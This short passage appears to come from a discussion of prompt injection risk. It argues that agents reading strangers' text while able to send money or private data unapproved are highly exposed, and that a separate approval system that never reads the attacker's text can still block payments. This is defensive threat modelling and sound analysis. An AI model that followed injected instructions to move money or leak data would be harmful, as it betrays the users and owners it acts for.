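The pessimistic case seems stronger to me for an agent that reads text from strangers and can also send money or private data without anyone's approval. An attacker needs only one instruction that works, and can keep trying. The optimistic case is stronger where a separate system has to approve risky actions, especially if that system doesn't read the stranger's text. It can stop a payment even after the attacker has fooled the model.
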